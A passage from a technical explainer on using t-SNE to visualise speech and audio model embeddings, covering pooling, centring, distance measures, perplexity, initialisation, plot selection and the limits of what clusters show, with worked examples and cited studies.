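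Real vectors are less tidy, because each layer mixes information between positions. An encoder that processes the whole clip at once can spread information about the second voice to earlier positions, but a left-to-right language model can't, because the first 240 vectors come before the second person speaks.

However, the maximum is sensitive to noise and brief spikes, as Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan (2026) point out in *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings*. A click could therefore have the same effect as a second voice. They compared ways of summarising recordings of machines to detect faults. Across four embedding models, the average scored 65.1 per cent, the maximum 64.9 and the best alternative 66.1. The maximum did better than the average for one model and worse for another. The differences are small, but the task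 doesn't isolate events as short as the one in the example.

*Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) compared six encoders on 13 datasets and reports that a single summary vector can lose brief, scattered sounds, which makes the embeddings look poorer than they are. In *AURA* (2026), a study of how models locate sounds, probes found the direction of a lone source 43.4 per cent of the time from single vectors and at least 50.3 per cent of the time from vectors pooled over the whole clip. A source's direction probably stays about the same during a clip, so averaging removes noise without removing the signal.

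The vector at the last position tends to hold information used to predict the next word, so prompts such as "Transcribe this" and "How many people are speaking?" could produce different plots of the same clips. Text before the audio can also affect every audio vector, which is why Rahul and colleagues gave Gemma no text. Text after the audio leaves the audio vectors unchanged, because later positions don't affect earlier ones.

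For matched pairs, you usually know when the speaker changes. Averaging the vectors from that point on, over the same stretch in both versions, captures the change without relying on a single position.

### Whole clips and single speech sounds

A dot can also represent a short segment, such as one speech sound in the SpidR plot. Using short segments favours phonetic form. Mixing segments and whole clips in one plot creates another problem.

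In *USAD 2.0*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) plotted embeddings from their audio encoder, which they designed for speech, environmental sounds and music. They used layer 40 of 48, the layer that performed best when they connected the encoder to a language model. They averaged the embeddings over the full recording for environmental sounds, musical instruments and singing, but over each individual speech sound for speech.

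The plot showed four large clusters, one for each kind of audio. Environmental sounds and instruments formed tight groups within their clusters, while speech sounds overlapped slightly. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model "effectively disentangles multiple input domains" and attribute the overlap to the connected nature of speech.

Each of the four kinds of audio came from its own dataset, with its own recording conditions, and only speech consisted of short segments. Any of these differences could contribute to the large clusters, although a good encoder should separate the four kinds anyway because they differ a great deal. A better comparison would include speech and singing by the same people in the same room, cut into segments of the same length.

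The slight overlap between speech sounds could also come partly from blurred boundaries between segments. This version of the encoder produces one vector every 40 milliseconds, so a short sound may get only one or two, and these may include part of the next sound. Rahul and colleagues divided the same speech collection into 40-millisecond windows and found that in nearly a third of those containing speech, no single sound filled at least 80 per cent of the window. But excluding these windows hardly changed their probe's score, so blurred boundaries may explain little of the overlap.

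The choice of layer also changed how speech appeared in the plots. The four large clusters were already present in the lower layers of USAD 2.0, but related speech sounds lay closer together there than in the upper layers. Someone who saw only layer 40 might therefore conclude that the encoder has little phonetic organisation.

### Centring, scaling and distance

All the embeddings from a model may share a large common component. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a study of how harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, encountered an extreme case in one of Kimi-Audio's two encoders. The mean of all the embeddings accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of their length. Before computing cosine distances, the researchers subtracted this mean from every embedding:

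$$\tilde e_i = e_i - \mu$$

A two-dimensional example shows why. The embeddings (1000, 20) and (1000, −20) lie on opposite sides of their mean, (1000, 0), yet their cosine similarity is 0.9992, close to the value of 1 for identical vectors. After centring, they become (0, 20) and (0, −20), with a similarity of −1. Rounding can make the problem worse, because 0.9992 becomes exactly 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many large models run. It is therefore safer to compute the distances at higher precision.

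In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in emotion2vec, an encoder for recognising emotion in speech. Random pairs of recordings had similarities between 0.92 and 0.98, so they too subtracted the mean to remove the common component. They then tested whether a clip lay closer to one with the same emotion but different words than to one with the same words but a different emotion, all in the same voice. On a collection of acted speech, it did so 3.4 per cent of the time, when chance is 50 per cent, so the words still outweighed the emotion after centring. When all three clips had the same speaker and words, the figure was 63 per cent.

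Nearest neighbours can be meaningful even when all the similarities are high. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) searched 1,000 Spanish sentences for spoken words by comparing uncentred vectors from the encoder XLSR-53. Among the ten sentences ranked closest to a query, 55 per cent contained the word, compared with 17 per cent for a standard set of acoustic features. Even the layers with the most tightly bunched similarities remained useful. The result is slightly inflated because the search included the sentence each query came from. It also comes from comparing aligned sequences of vectors, not one pooled vector per clip.

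Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the mean cancels out when you subtract one embedding from another. It can change which points are neighbours under cosine distance. Before centring, a large shared mean makes cosine distance rank neighbours in roughly the same order as Euclidean distance. After centring, cosine distance depends only on the direction in which each recording differs from the mean, not on how far it differs.

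The mean you subtract must come from all the recordings together. Subtracting the one-voice average from the one-voice clips and the two-voice average from the two-voice clips removes the difference between the groups' averages, which may be what you wanted to see.

If one dimension varies far more than the rest, it dominates both kinds of distance even after centring, and the plot may show little else. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation (standardising) gives them all the same weight, but it also amplifies dimensions that contain mostly noise. Another option is to compare the rank order of the numbers within each vector, so that a single huge value can't dominate. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested this on 19 text encoders and found that the rank-based measure improved the average correlation by 0.053 over cosine for the nine with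 a dominant dimension and made no difference for the other ten. Speech encoders may behave differently.

If you scale every embedding to length 1, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance hardly matters, because

$$\|x-y\|^2 = 2\,(1-\cos(x,y))$$

and both rank the neighbours identically. The practical question is whether the length of an embedding contains something you want to keep. Euclidean distance takes length into account, whereas cosine distance ignores it.

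### Choosing which plots to publish

With so many combinations, researchers can easily make dozens of plots and publish the clearest. Papadopoulos and Harte (2025) describe their selection unusually openly in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*. They studied AV-HuBERT, a model that recognises speech from sound and video of the speaker's face. They asked whether its embeddings group by viseme, a class of speech sounds that look alike on the lips, such as "b", "p" and "m".

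The researchers averaged the vectors from the middle third of each viseme to reduce the influence of neighbouring sounds, then plotted 500 examples per class using cosine distance and a perplexity of 30. They made "a large number of plots" with three kinds of input: video alone, video with clear sound and video with noisy sound. One plot for each input at each of the model's 12 layers would make 36, but the paper prints two, both from layer 11, the last before the decoder. It describes the plots for noisy sound as falling between those for the other two inputs but doesn't show them.

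The researchers also ran t-SNE three times and chose plots that preserved the original neighbours well and were "visually appealing". Checking the neighbours is sensible, but choosing by appearance is risky because clear groups usually look more appealing than blurred ones. If each run had a one-in-five chance of making the groups look unusually clean, picking the cleanest of three would produce such a plot about half the time.

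Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the chosen plots, because they also trained small classifiers on the embeddings. At the last layer, these identified the viseme 69 per cent of the time from video alone, 85 per cent with noisy sound and 93 per cent with clear sound. The scores for individual visemes also mostly agree with the plots. The class containing "k" and "g", which are hard to see on the lips, clustered poorly in the video-only plot, and its classification score rose by 0.34 with clear sound. For the easily visible "f" and "v", the gain was only 0.06. However, readers can't check how typical the two plots are of the other layers.

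The simplest safeguard is to choose the layer, pooling and distance before looking at any plots, using a criterion other than how clearly the colours separate. Chang and colleagues, for example, picked layer 40 based on benchmark performance. For exploratory work, a grid of small plots covering every layer lets readers see whether the published pattern is typical.

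## How t-SNE places the points

Once you have chosen the recordings, the layer and the distance measure, you have one vector per clip and can compute the distance between any two clips. t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, uses these distances to place a dot for each clip on a page. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced it as a variation on stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Sam Roweis published in 2002. Both methods convert the distances in the original space into probabilities that describe which clips are neighbours. They then move the dots until the distances on the page give roughly the same probabilities.

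### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Number the clips from 1 to $n$ and let $x_i$ be the embedding of clip $i$. t-SNE centres a Gaussian, or bell curve, on $x_i$ and gives every other clip $j$ the weight $g_{j|i} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two embeddings. The probability of clip $j$ is its share of all the weights:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{j|i}}{\sum_{k\neq i} g_{k|i}}$$

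Clips close to clip $i$ get high probabilities, and distant clips get probabilities near zero. Dividing by the sum over all the other clips $k$ makes the probabilities for clip $i$ add up to 1. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ is the width of the bell curve.

Suppose a clip has three neighbours, A, B and C, at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, and that $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$. The weights are then $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-4}$, which add up to 0.5215:

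| Neighbour | Squared distance | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.7054 |
| B | 2 | 0.1353 | 0.2595 |
| C | 4 | 0.0183 | 0.0351 |

C is twice as far away as A, but its probability is 20 times lower. Adding 100 to each squared distance, to give 101, 102 and 104, would leave the probabilities exactly the same. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove limits on what a plot can show.

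Perplexity measures how many neighbours a clip effectively has:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_{j} p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of probabilities for clip $i$, and $H$ is their entropy, which is highest when they are all equal. In the example, $H$ is about 1.03 and the perplexity is about 2.04. The clip effectively has about two neighbours, because C's probability is very small. Three equal probabilities would give a perplexity of 3.

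You choose the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that produces it for each clip. It tries a value, computes the perplexity, then widens the curve if the result is too low or narrows it if the result is too high. To reach a perplexity of 2.5 in the example, it would raise $2\sigma_i^2$ from 1 to about 1.74, which changes the probabilities to about 0.57, 0.32 and 0.10. Clips in crowded regions end up with narrow curves and isolated clips with wide ones, so all have the same effective number of neighbours.

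The probabilities in the two directions can differ. A clip with a loud cough may lie far from all the others. Its nearest neighbour still gets a high probability, but the cough clip gets almost none in return, because that neighbour has closer clips around it. t-SNE therefore averages the two directions:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Dividing by $2n$ makes the values for all pairs add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered using one bandwidth for the whole dataset instead, but an outlier would then have tiny probabilities with every other clip, and its position would barely affect the result. Averaging keeps the sum of the probabilities involving any one clip above $1/(2n)$.

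### Similarities on the page and the heavy tail

Let $y_i$ be the position of clip $i$ on the page. t-SNE uses a different curve for the dots. It gives each pair the weight $w_{ij} = 1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, and the similarity of two dots is their share of the weights of all pairs:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}}$$

The "t" in t-SNE comes from the Student t-distribution the method uses, which has one degree of freedom. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances.

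t-SNE uses the heavy tail because a page has too little room, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a page only three can. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available space by 1,024 in ten dimensions but by only four on a page. If a clip's neighbours fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, about 99.9 per cent of them lie in the outer half of its radius. When the closest neighbours are placed at the right distance on a page, there isn't enough room to place all the others at the right distance too, so they end up too far out.

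SNE used a Gaussian on the page as well. Each dot that was too far out then pulled weakly on the dot in the middle. Together, the many weak pulls crushed the dots towards the centre and closed the gaps between natural clusters.

The t-distribution's heavy tail lets moderately distant clips lie far apart on the page without this pull. Two dots with half the maximum similarity are 0.83 apart under the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ and 1 apart under the t-distribution. At one per cent of the maximum, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. The t-distribution therefore keeps close neighbours at about the same distance but places much less similar clips more than four times as far apart. Some of the white space in any t-SNE plot comes from this choice of curve.

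### What the cost punishes

t-SNE looks for the positions that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss is zero if the two sets of similarities match exactly. It isn't symmetric, because each term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, the pair's probability in the original space. True neighbours with a low similarity in the plot therefore add a lot to the loss. Points that are far apart in the original space but close together in the plot add almost nothing directly, but they leave less similarity for the true neighbours, because the similarities in the plot must sum to 1.

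You can see the difference by applying the same formula to the example clip's probabilities for its three neighbours. One faulty layout moves A, the nearest neighbour, out to C's distance, and another moves C in to A's distance.

| Layout | Similarity of A | Similarity of B | Similarity of C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0 |
| A moved out | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 1.01 |
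| C moved in | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.41 |

The penalty for separating the true neighbour is about two and a half times the penalty for placing the non-neighbour close by. If C's squared distance were 9 instead of 4, the penalties would be about 4.5 and 0.55. The penalty for separating neighbours keeps growing with their distance in the plot, while the penalty for one misplaced non-neighbour levels off.

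t-SNE's cost function penalizes placing clips far apart in the plot when they are close in the original space, whether or not they share a label. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted ten photographs each of 40 people, after compressing the pixels of each photograph to 30 numbers, and some people's photographs split into two clusters. Usually the person had turned their head, changed expression or put on glasses in some of them. Van der Maaten and Hinton doubt that all ten photographs of such a person form a natural group when distance is measured by pixels. If one speaker's clips split into whispered and normal speech, the explanation may be the same.

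### Moving the dots

t-SNE starts with all the dots packed close together and improves the layout by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every dot a short way in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The gradient for dot $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,(y_i-y_j)\left(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}$$

If $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the dots are too far apart and attract each other. If $p_{ij}$ is smaller, they repel each other. The last factor weakens the force over long distances. For the same mismatch, two dots 10 units apart exert about a fifth as much force on each other as two dots 1 unit apart.

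Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, a guide for biologists who plot cells by gene activity, rewrite the cost to separate the two forces:

$$C = \text{constant} - \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\ln w_{ij} + \ln\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$$

Minimising the first sum pulls neighbours together. The second pushes all pairs apart, whether or not they are neighbours.

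Dots that belong together may start on opposite sides of the page with other clusters in between. Van der Maaten and Hinton address this with early exaggeration, which multiplies all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant at the start. The similarities on the page still add up to only 1, so they can't match the inflated values, and attraction outweighs repulsion. Clusters become tight, with empty space between them, so they can move past each other more easily. The 2008 paper used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. According to Kobak and Berens, the later standard is a factor of 12 for the first 250 steps.

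The algorithm can still get stuck in one of many local minima, layouts where no small movement of the dots lowers the loss but a quite different arrangement might. The result therefore depends on where the dots start and how they move.

### Perplexity

The perplexity can affect whether a plot appears to group clips by wording or by meaning. Take the earlier example of ten people who each record 20 requests in three phrasings. Suppose that the voice makes no difference to the embeddings. Let the squared distance between two clips be 1 if they have the same phrasing, 2 if they have the same request in another phrasing, and 4 if they have different requests. Each clip then has 9, 20 and 570 neighbours of these kinds. Solving for the bandwidth gives the share of a clip's neighbour probability that goes to each kind:

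| Perplexity | Same phrasing | Same request, other phrasing | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 30 | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| 100 | 49% | 23% | 28% |

At a perplexity of 10, there is almost no attraction between the three phrasings of a request, so they may end up in different parts of the plot. The distances reflect both wording and meaning, but you might conclude from the plot that the model groups only by wording. At 30, this attraction is much stronger, and the phrasings are more likely to form a larger group. At 100, more than a quarter of the attraction is towards unrelated requests. That part is spread over 570 clips, so the groups probably wouldn't disappear, but they might be less clearly separated.

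The largest possible perplexity for $n$ clips is $n-1$, where all the probabilities are equal and the plot contains no information about the embeddings. A small collection of 20 exchanges in two versions each has 40 clips and a maximum of 39, so the common default of 30 treats most of the collection as neighbours of every clip.

Very low perplexity values can make t-SNE show groups that aren't in the data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted 500 random points that had no groups. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed distinct clumps.

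Van der Maaten and Hinton describe the results as fairly robust to the choice of perplexity and give 5 to 50 as typical values. The manual for scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used implementation, recommends the same range but warns that different values can change the results significantly. Dataset size may explain much of the disagreement. Kobak and Berens found similar plots at perplexities of 20, 50 and 80 for a dataset of 23,822 cells, where even 80 is about 0.3 per cent of the points. In a dataset of 600 clips, 5 to 50 is about 1 to 8 per cent of the points.

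*Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) notes that there is no principled way to find the best perplexity. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares changing the perplexity to adjusting the focus of a microscope. It recommends trying several values and publishing extra plots when they show different aspects of the data. For the 600 clips, perplexities of 5, 10, 30 and 50 would be reasonable.

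Using the labels to choose the perplexity makes the plot much weaker as evidence. *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual objects in an astronomical survey, reports tuning the perplexity so that objects with similar catalogue classifications would group together. This suited the search, which used the plot to find candidates and then inspected their spectra. But if you choose the perplexity that best separates harmful from harmless requests, you can't use that separation to show that the model distinguishes them.

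### Initialisation and seeds

The dots can start at random positions or in a scaled-down principal component analysis (PCA) plot, which projects the embeddings onto the two directions in which they vary most. If the start is random, a number called the seed determines the starting layout.

*Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) compared random and PCA starts for several variants of t-SNE on biological data. Across three runs with random starts, the main clusters remained recognisable but changed places, while the PCA start produced the same layout each time. The type of start had little effect on how well the clusters separated, changing the silhouette score, a measure of separation, by less than 0.01 on average across the datasets.

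Plots can vary more between runs for some data. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop, at a perplexity of 2. Two runs produced an unbroken ring, and the other three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, five runs produced plots that looked the same apart from rotation and reflection.

Kobak and Berens recommend the PCA start because it preserves more of the large-scale arrangement of the data and makes the plot reproducible. They answer the concern that it imposes an artificial structure by noting that a random start also imposes one, which is arbitrary. In their tests, the PCA start preserved close neighbours as well as a random start did. The starting positions must be close to zero or the optimisation may fail, so Kobak and Berens scale them to give the first component a standard deviation of 0.0001.

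When t-SNE starts from a PCA layout, rerunning it with new seeds tests very little, because every run begins with the same layout. A better check uses one run with a PCA start and several with random starts.

Van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in running t-SNE several times and picking the best plot, since the aim is to see structure in the existing data, not to predict anything new. This is reasonable for exploration, but if the plot is meant to support a claim about a model, it is safer to pick the run with the lowest final loss, because the loss doesn't depend on the labels. Losses are comparable only between runs on the same embeddings with the same perplexity.

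### Learning rate, number of steps and sample size

The learning rate controls how far the dots move at each step. According to scikit-learn's manual, if the rate is too high, the plot may look like a ball of evenly spaced dots. If it is too low, most of the dots may remain in a dense cloud with a few outliers. Kobak and Berens found that raising the rate, up to about $n/10$ for $n$ dots, preserved close neighbours better but hardly affected the large-scale arrangement. They recommend $n/12$ whenever this is above 200, the older default.

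Scikit-learn defines the learning rate differently from many other t-SNE packages, so 200 in scikit-learn corresponds to 800 in those packages. Its automatic setting divides the number of clips by 48, with a minimum of 50. For 600 clips it uses 50, which corresponds to 200 in those packages.

"Default settings" is also ambiguous. Since version 1.2, scikit-learn's *TSNE* has started from PCA and set the learning rate automatically by default. Earlier versions started from random positions with a learning rate of 200. NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics processors, still starts from random positions by default.

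The algorithm needs enough steps for the dots to settle. Wattenberg and colleagues stopped some runs after 10 to 120 steps and got clusters squeezed into lines or even single points. They advise readers to suspect an early stop when a plot has these shapes. They used 5,000 steps for most of their examples, while scikit-learn's default is 1,000. No fixed number suits every dataset, so it is best to check that the layout has stopped changing. In a run of only 300 steps, early exaggeration would last for the first 250, and the clusters would probably look tighter than in a finished plot.

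Adding clips changes the plot even if the settings stay the same. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters, two of them much closer to each other than to the third. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well. With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried showed it well. At a fixed perplexity, each clip's neighbours make up a smaller share of a larger collection, so the plot reflects more local structure.

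To capture broader structure, Kobak and Berens suggest a large perplexity equal to 1 per cent of the sample size, which they combine with the usual 30 by averaging the two sets of probabilities. This is useful only for collections well above 3,000 clips, where 1 per cent is well above 30. For 600 clips, it is only 6. They also warn that for collections far above 100,000, standard settings can break continuous clusters into pieces and leave little white space even between distinct ones. Because sample size and settings affect the plot, it is best to compare two models using the same clips and settings.

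For very large collections, Kobak and Berens also keep a mild exaggeration factor of about 4 throughout the run. This makes clusters more compact and widens the gaps between them. Unlike early exaggeration, it changes the loss function that the final layout minimises, so readers need to know about it before they compare how well separated the clusters look in two plots. De Bodt and colleagues advise keeping the defaults for most of these technical settings.

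### PCA and UMAP

A PCA plot is a flat projection, so two points can't be further apart in it than in the original space, as long as nobody has rescaled the axes. A wide gap between two groups is therefore real, but groups that overlap in the first two components may separate in a later one. When de Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, the first two components accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variance and showed no clear groups, whereas t-SNE showed clusters for topics and individual countries. Kobak and Berens compared the two methods on 15,500 artificial points in 15 groups. t-SNE preserved 13 per cent of each point's ten nearest neighbours and PCA almost none, but PCA preserved the distances between points better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with the original distances, compared with 0.51 for t-SNE. t-SNE still showed all 15 groups, so it can keep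 a point in the right group while losing most of its nearest neighbours.

Researchers often use PCA to reduce the embeddings to about 50 dimensions before running t-SNE. This saves time and removes some noise, but it can also remove the property you are looking for, because PCA drops directions with little variance whatever they contain. Sauter and colleagues' groups of similar-sounding words differed in only a few of 768 directions. For a few thousand clips, it is usually practical to run t-SNE on the full embeddings too and compare the plots.

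UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also places neighbours together, but it uses stronger attraction relative to repulsion than t-SNE does. De Bodt and colleagues found that this makes clusters more compact and more pronounced. Kobak and Berens estimate that the effect is similar to running t-SNE with a constant exaggeration of about 4. A wider gap in a UMAP plot than in a t-SNE plot of the same clips is therefore not evidence that the model separates them more strongly. Some apparent differences between the methods come from their starting positions, and *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* notes that they perform similarly when they start from the same layout. PCA is a useful second view because it distorts the data in a different way. UMAP is a less independent check because it uses the same kind of neighbour information as t-SNE.

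### What a published plot should report

De Bodt and colleagues ask researchers to state the software version and settings, and to mention any range of settings they tried. They also advise removing the numbers from the axes, because distances on the page have no fixed meaning, and using the same scale in both directions so that the plot isn't stretched. For a plot of speech embeddings, the caption or methods section should give:

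- the number of clips in each group, and any clips left out
- the model, component and layer, and how the researchers reduced each recording to one vector
- any centring or scaling, and the number of PCA dimensions kept, with their share of the variance
- the distance measure
- the software and its version
- the perplexity, the other values tried and the reason for the choice
- the type of start, the seed, the number of runs and how the researchers picked the one shown
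- the learning rate, the number of steps, and the strength and duration of any exaggeration
- the final cost and the share of nearest neighbours preserved

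## What clusters, gaps and overlaps do and do not show

If a model's embeddings form compact groups that are far apart, t-SNE normally shows those groups as separate, and mathematicians have proved this for idealised data. But a plot can also show clear groups when the embeddings are barely separated, or show none when the embeddings have clear groups.

### What the proofs guarantee

The two main proofs cover early exaggeration, the first phase of a run, when attraction outweighs repulsion. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, assume that any two points in the same group have at least a certain neighbour probability. They prove that each group's dots then contract exponentially fast into a small patch. The less probability the group shares with other groups, the smaller the patch. Their proof does not rule out two patches overlapping, although they consider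 this extremely unlikely with a random start.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, did prove that the patches stay apart. They call a group visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as they are from any dot outside the group. t-SNE makes every group visible, with high probability, if each group has a squared distance $D$ that meets two conditions:

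- The group is roughly round. No two of its points have a squared distance below $D/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51 per cent of its group within $D$.
- The groups are well separated. Points in different groups have a squared distance of at least $(1+\gamma \ln n)$ times the larger of their two values of $D$.

$\gamma$ sets how much the distances within a group may vary, and more variation requires more separation between groups. For 600 clips and $\gamma = 0.1$, the squared distance between clips in different groups must be at least $1.64D$, so the distance must be at least about 28 per cent greater than $\sqrt{D}$. The proof assumes large datasets with many dimensions, so these figures only illustrate the conditions.

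Arora and his co-authors show that t-SNE can separate groups whose centres are close together or even identical. They generated ten bell-shaped clouds of points whose centres were only half a cloud's radius apart. PCA and a random projection merged the clouds, but t-SNE separated them. They also proved that if two clouds have the same centre but one is at least 1.5 times as wide, t-SNE can still show the narrower one as a patch. A separate patch therefore doesn't prove that two groups differ on average. For example, if studio and street recordings had the same average embedding but the street recordings varied more, the studio recordings might still form their own patch.

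Real data rarely meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked nine datasets with known groups. In every one, more than half of the pairs they checked were too close for the separation condition, whatever value of $\gamma$ they tried. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition also failed for 46 per cent of same-group pairs in a set of handwritten digits they had used as an example. t-SNE still showed those digits as clear groups. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the proofs don't explain most of the method's success in practice.

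Linderman and Steinerberger also say that if the data are clustered and early exaggeration is strong enough, the number of separate patches in the plot is a lower bound on the number of groups in the data. But this assumes the data are clustered, which is often what a researcher hopes to learn from the plot.

### The silhouette score

To compare the separation in a plot with the separation in the original space, you need a measure that works in both. The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, is the most common. For clip $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other clips in its group and $b(i)$ its average distance to the clips in the nearest other group. Its score is

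$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

A dataset's score is the average of its clips' scores. It is close to 1 if the groups are far apart compared with their width, and 0 if clips are as close to another group as to their own. A clip with a negative score is closer to another group than to its own.

The ten clouds are in a space with many dimensions, so two random points from the same cloud have a squared distance of about 2, measured in squared radii. If the centres are half a radius apart, points from different clouds have a squared distance of about $2 + 0.5^2 = 2.25$. The silhouette score is then $1 - \sqrt{2/2.25}$, or about 0.06. t-SNE showed clear groups even though the clouds were only slightly separated by this measure.

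### The same plot from almost no separation

Bergam and colleagues prove that there is no lower limit. Suppose 600 clips form two groups of 300, such as clips with one voice and clips with two. Let the squared distance between clips be 1 within a group and 4 between groups. The distances are then 1 and 2, and the silhouette score is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$.

Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{104}$, or about 10.05 and 10.20, and lowers the silhouette score to about 0.015, but the plot stays the same. As in the earlier example with neighbours A, B and C, the added constant multiplies all of a clip's weights by the same factor, so the neighbour probabilities don't change. The loss for any layout is therefore unchanged, and runs on the original and increased distances move the dots in exactly the same way if they start from the same positions.

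| Added to each squared distance | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score | Share of variance due to the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 31.64 | 31.69 | 0.0015 | 0.15% |

All four rows produce the same plot. It preserves the order of neighbours, since each clip is still closer to every clip in its own group than to any clip in the other. But you can't tell from the plot how strongly the groups are separated.

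Something close to this can easily happen with real embeddings. Suppose each clip has an extra dimension of its own, in which its value is $\sqrt{50}$ and every other clip's value is 0. Any two clips then differ in two of the extra dimensions, and each difference adds 50 to their squared distance, for a total of 100. In a speech model, the extra dimensions could represent features unique to one recording, such as a passing noise or the exact timing of the words. Random variation spread over thousands of dimensions has nearly the same effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

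A model can retain the distinction even when the silhouette score is low. In every row of the table, the two groups lie about 1.7 apart along one direction, which a linear probe could use to separate them. A clear plot is therefore better evidence that the embeddings contain a distinction than that the distinction is one of the main ways they are organised. In the third row, 98.5 per cent of the variance is unrelated to the number of voices.

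Bergam and colleagues took measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells and built a second dataset from them whose groups were much less separated. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable. They also proved that every plot t-SNE can produce can come from data in which all the distances between points are nearly equal. To demonstrate this, they took 200 equidistant points and changed the distances very slightly, in ways designed to produce particular plots. The resulting plots looked completely different from one another.

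The plots match exactly only if t-SNE is run on the full embeddings. Reducing the embeddings with PCA first removes some of the added variation, so the plots change somewhat. In tests with 1,000 points from two clouds in 100 dimensions, the researchers still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores. UMAP also produced similar plots of the cell data and its impostor, although the groups changed places.

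The width of a gap in the plot is also a poor measure of separation. In the example with 600 clips, at the usual perplexity of 30, all of each clip's neighbour probability goes to clips in its own group. Nothing then pulls the two groups together, and the loss falls a little whenever they move further apart, so the width of the gap depends largely on when the run stops.

### Groups that are not in the data

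t-SNE can also split data that have no groups. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, ran it on 2,000 points spread uniformly along a straight line, at a perplexity of 5. The plots showed the line in many separate pieces, with breaks in different places depending on the start. They also ran it nine times on an even grid of 400 points, at a perplexity of 4. Two of the runs split the grid into two well-separated pieces, and all nine had smaller splits.

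If 400 recordings differed only in pitch and loudness, both in even steps, they might form a grid in the original space. If a t-SNE plot showed them as two separate patches, a reader could easily conclude that the model had learned two kinds of voice.

Both perplexities are at or below the bottom of the usual range, which makes such breaks more likely. But Linderman and Steinerberger also got a tangled line with the default settings of a standard implementation. They explain that the dots first contract and interlock, and that the rest of the run can't untangle them.

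A lower loss doesn't reliably mean a more faithful plot. For the line, Haridas and Murray report a loss of −5.482 from a random start and −5.476 from a PCA start, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The random start had the slightly better loss, but the PCA start preserved the line's connections better. An unbroken straight line had a much worse loss of −1.123, although this exaggerates the difference because they drew it at its original length, and stretching it would have lowered the loss. Choosing the run with the lowest loss still keeps the labels from influencing the choice.

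The two mathematicians also explain why t-SNE can stop at so many different layouts. Assuming two conjectures that they have not proved, they show that for data with perfect rotational symmetry, the loss has infinitely many layouts in which attraction and repulsion balance. Real embeddings don't have this symmetry. Their experiments are another reason to run t-SNE from several random starts, since a gap that moves or disappears between runs is probably an artefact.

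### Groups that the plot misses

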